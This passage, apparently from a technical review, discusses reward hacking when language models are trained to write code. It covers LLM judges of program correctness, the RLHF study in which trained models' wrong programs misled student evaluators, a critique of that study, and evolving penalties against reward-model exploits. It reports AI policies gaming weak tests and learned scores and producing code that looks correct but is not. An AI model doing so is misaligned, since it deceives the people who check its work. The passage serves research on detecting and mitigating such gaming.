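A model that reads the code might also catch errors that weak tests miss. In an exploratory part of the leaky-test study, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge rewarded programs without running them. For programs by two of the small models, it rated a correct program above a confirmed wrong one about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and judging by length gave 63% to 67%. For programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote, it ranked those that passed the extra tests above those that failed them only 62% of the time. Another large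 model did about as badly on the same programs, so bias towards its own work probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to see, which would make a learned score least useful as a second check when the policy has become good.

When only some problems have tests, developers can still use those tests to audit the learned score. Masud and colleagues recommend reporting how well the score agrees with the test results and watching for the point in training where the score keeps rising but the test results stop improving.

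### Did training teach models to write misleading code?

If people judge programs by looking for obvious faults, training on their approval could produce programs without obvious faults instead of correct ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

For the programming task, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated this. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest. Ten students then judged programs written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code.

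After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, while the share of correct ones hardly rose. Their judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some wrong programs passed every test the student had written.

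Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the setup may explain much of this. Their strongest evidence concerns the original paper's other task, answering questions about a long story. The training code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500, so the policy usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, the policy could only learn to sound convincing. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, correctness rose along with the reward.

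They didn't establish that the missing text caused the original result. When they cut the stories again in their new setup, the answers became much less accurate, but the pattern of rising reward and falling correctness didn't return. The original team stands by its conclusion. It replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it.

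The programming result is more credible. The code also truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions because they were too long, and a policy that can't read the whole problem may still pass the two easiest tests, which would bias the result in the reported direction. But the critics didn't repeat the programming experiment and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect.

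Even if the numbers are reliable, they are evidence about weak tests more than about learned preferences. The policy trained on roughly the checks the students later made, and the students then found its mistakes harder to catch. Zhang's policies also trained on a few easy tests and improved on new problems, but those problems were much simpler, and nobody measured how convincing the wrong programs were. In either case, the practical advice is to evaluate a policy with tests that its training reward didn't use.

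### Adding penalties as exploits appear

A developer can't list every exploit in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore have a language model extend the list during training. Every five steps, it reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their learned scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit that it finds in answers to at least two different prompts. A second, smaller model then checks every answer against the current list. The reward is

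r = s − λ × (number of penalties that apply)

where s is the learned score and λ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

The team tested this on counselling conversations and short stories, not code. With the learned score alone, the policy's scores kept rising while its results on outside benchmarks fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, the counselling benchmark ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the writing benchmark at 60.5 instead of 54.8. Both were also higher than the best result the learned score alone reached at any point in training. Retraining the reward model on examples of the bad habits didn't solve the problem alone.

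The method has to penalize a habit early, before every answer in a group has it, because it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. In a group of 16 where 10 answers have the habit, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the score of each of those 10 by about 0.19 and raises each of the others by about 0.31. Once all 16 have the habit, subtracting the average cancels the penalty, as it does when every program in a group is broken.

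For code, the approach seems well suited to habits with a recognisable form, such as handlers that catch every error or comments that stand in for missing work. For some of these, a developer could replace the second model with a search of the syntax tree, which would take less compute and be more consistent. The approach is much less suited to errors such as a minus sign where a plus belongs. The 55 wrong programs on Zhang's worst task shared no trick that a penalty could describe, and a test with a better-chosen input exposed them.
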